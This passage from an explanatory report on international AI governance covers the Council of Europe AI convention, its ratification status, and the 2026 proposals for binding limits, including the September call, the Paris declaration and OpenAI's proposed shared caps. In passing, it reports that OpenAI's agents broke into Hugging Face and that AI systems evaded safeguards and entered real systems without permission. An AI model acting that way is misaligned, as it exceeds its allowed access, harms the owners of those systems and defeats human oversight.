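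The payoff example suggests why such rules spread more easily than limits. If a disaster would lower a state's payoff by 10, a reporting rule that cuts the chance of disaster by three percentage points is worth 0.3 to that state. A state that gives up 0.2 to follow the rule therefore gains even if no other state adopts it, and it does not need a treaty. A state that gives up 4 to accept a limit would gain from acting alone only if the limit cut the chance of disaster by more than 40 points.

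People who agree on what the research shows can still disagree about how much evidence a law needs. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all helped write the first full International AI Safety Report, and they still disagreed about this.

### The Council of Europe's convention

An AI treaty does not require shared evidence to come first. The Council of Europe adopted one on 17 May 2024, as recorded in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The interim International AI Safety Report came out that same month, and the UN scientific panel did not yet exist.

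The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI treaty with the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to the website of its secretary general, Alain Berset. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part as observers. China was not among the negotiators. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The member states already had decades of shared law on these subjects, so they could start from existing duties instead of a scientific account of AI.

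The treaty's main duty covers AI systems used by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose (Council of the European Union, 2024). A party can apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take other appropriate measures, and must declare which. Norway chose the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures.

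Stoyanova stresses in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public bodies and private companies. Governments can exclude activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development. It also sets no limits on the capabilities of AI systems.

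Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the treaty was not especially binding because signatories could choose how to apply it to private companies, and that the security exemption weakened it further. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* also reports his view that the EU signed to spread the approach of its AI Act abroad.

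The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 but is still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only one ratification. That was the EU's, made on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Five signatories have to ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four had arrived in early December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until April 2027.

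The EU, the only party that has ratified the treaty, had the least to change because its own laws already covered nearly everything the treaty requires. Under a proposed decision on the EU Monitor website, the EU would carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and its other laws.

The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, but ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and a president who wants to ratify it.

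The treaty's biggest gaps concern defence, national security and private companies. Governments were protecting interests there that they already understood quite well, so better evidence about AI would not obviously have closed those gaps. Supporters of gathering evidence first could argue that the treaty requires so little because its negotiators knew so little about the risks, and that may be part of the explanation.

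### Proposals for binding limits since September 2026

Calls for firm limits multiplied after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by early September, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. An American ban would cover most of the leading developers without a treaty. Opponents could object that the United States would be restraining itself alone, which is the worst outcome in the example.

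Several commentators then argued for international action. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI, citing warnings from the heads of AI companies. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) considered the existing evidence sufficient and urged governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

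Governments asked for less in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders signed on 21 September and which is published on the Finnish president's website. The leaders wanted companies to adopt mandatory pre-release testing with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

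The leaders' call addresses two of the main obstacles, verification and thresholds, but only as something to explore. It also asks companies for mandatory testing, which is odd because only governments can make testing mandatory. The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and entered real systems without permission. The UN panel published its brief on the same day as the call, so the incident is more likely to have prompted the call than the panel's account of it.

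Reports disagree about how many countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission, and Aguirre counted 22. The original list has 20 countries and the Commission, with two signatures from Finland. It includes Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom or France.

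Aguirre welcomed the calls for coordination but asked every country to go further by licensing AI companies, holding executives criminally liable when their systems cause significant harm, halting AI that improves itself, and shutting out companies that fail basic safety requirements. The last demand resembles the trade restrictions that Barrett and Dannenberg recommended when fear of crossing a threshold is not enough to secure cooperation. A large market such as the EU could impose a real cost on the companies it excluded, but it would have to give up some of the best AI systems.

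The institute also reported that ministers and UN officials had called for negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would limit how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful companies' AI systems may become.

France hosted the next attempt. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call. Ten companies joined them, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

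The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised independent evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This language is stronger than the New Delhi Declaration's, but the text is still a declaration, and a company's duties under it depend on what its own government requires.

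One of the most concrete promises in Paris was to publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold risk assessments, stress-test results and testing tools. Governments looking for firmer commitments had again found it easiest to agree on a shared evidence resource. The repository could address a real obstacle, since it would contain some of what companies know. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive findings", and the results most useful for locating a dangerous threshold are probably sensitive.

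On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits that AI developers would share. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the company's leaders wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They suggested a cap on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improve, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

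The proposal is closer to an actual limit than anything the governments signed that autumn, but it would be a voluntary pledge between competitors, each of which could gain from breaking it first. The developers would also need to measure how much smarter than people a system is, and no accepted scale for that exists. Without one, they would be in much the same position as the students who knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips.
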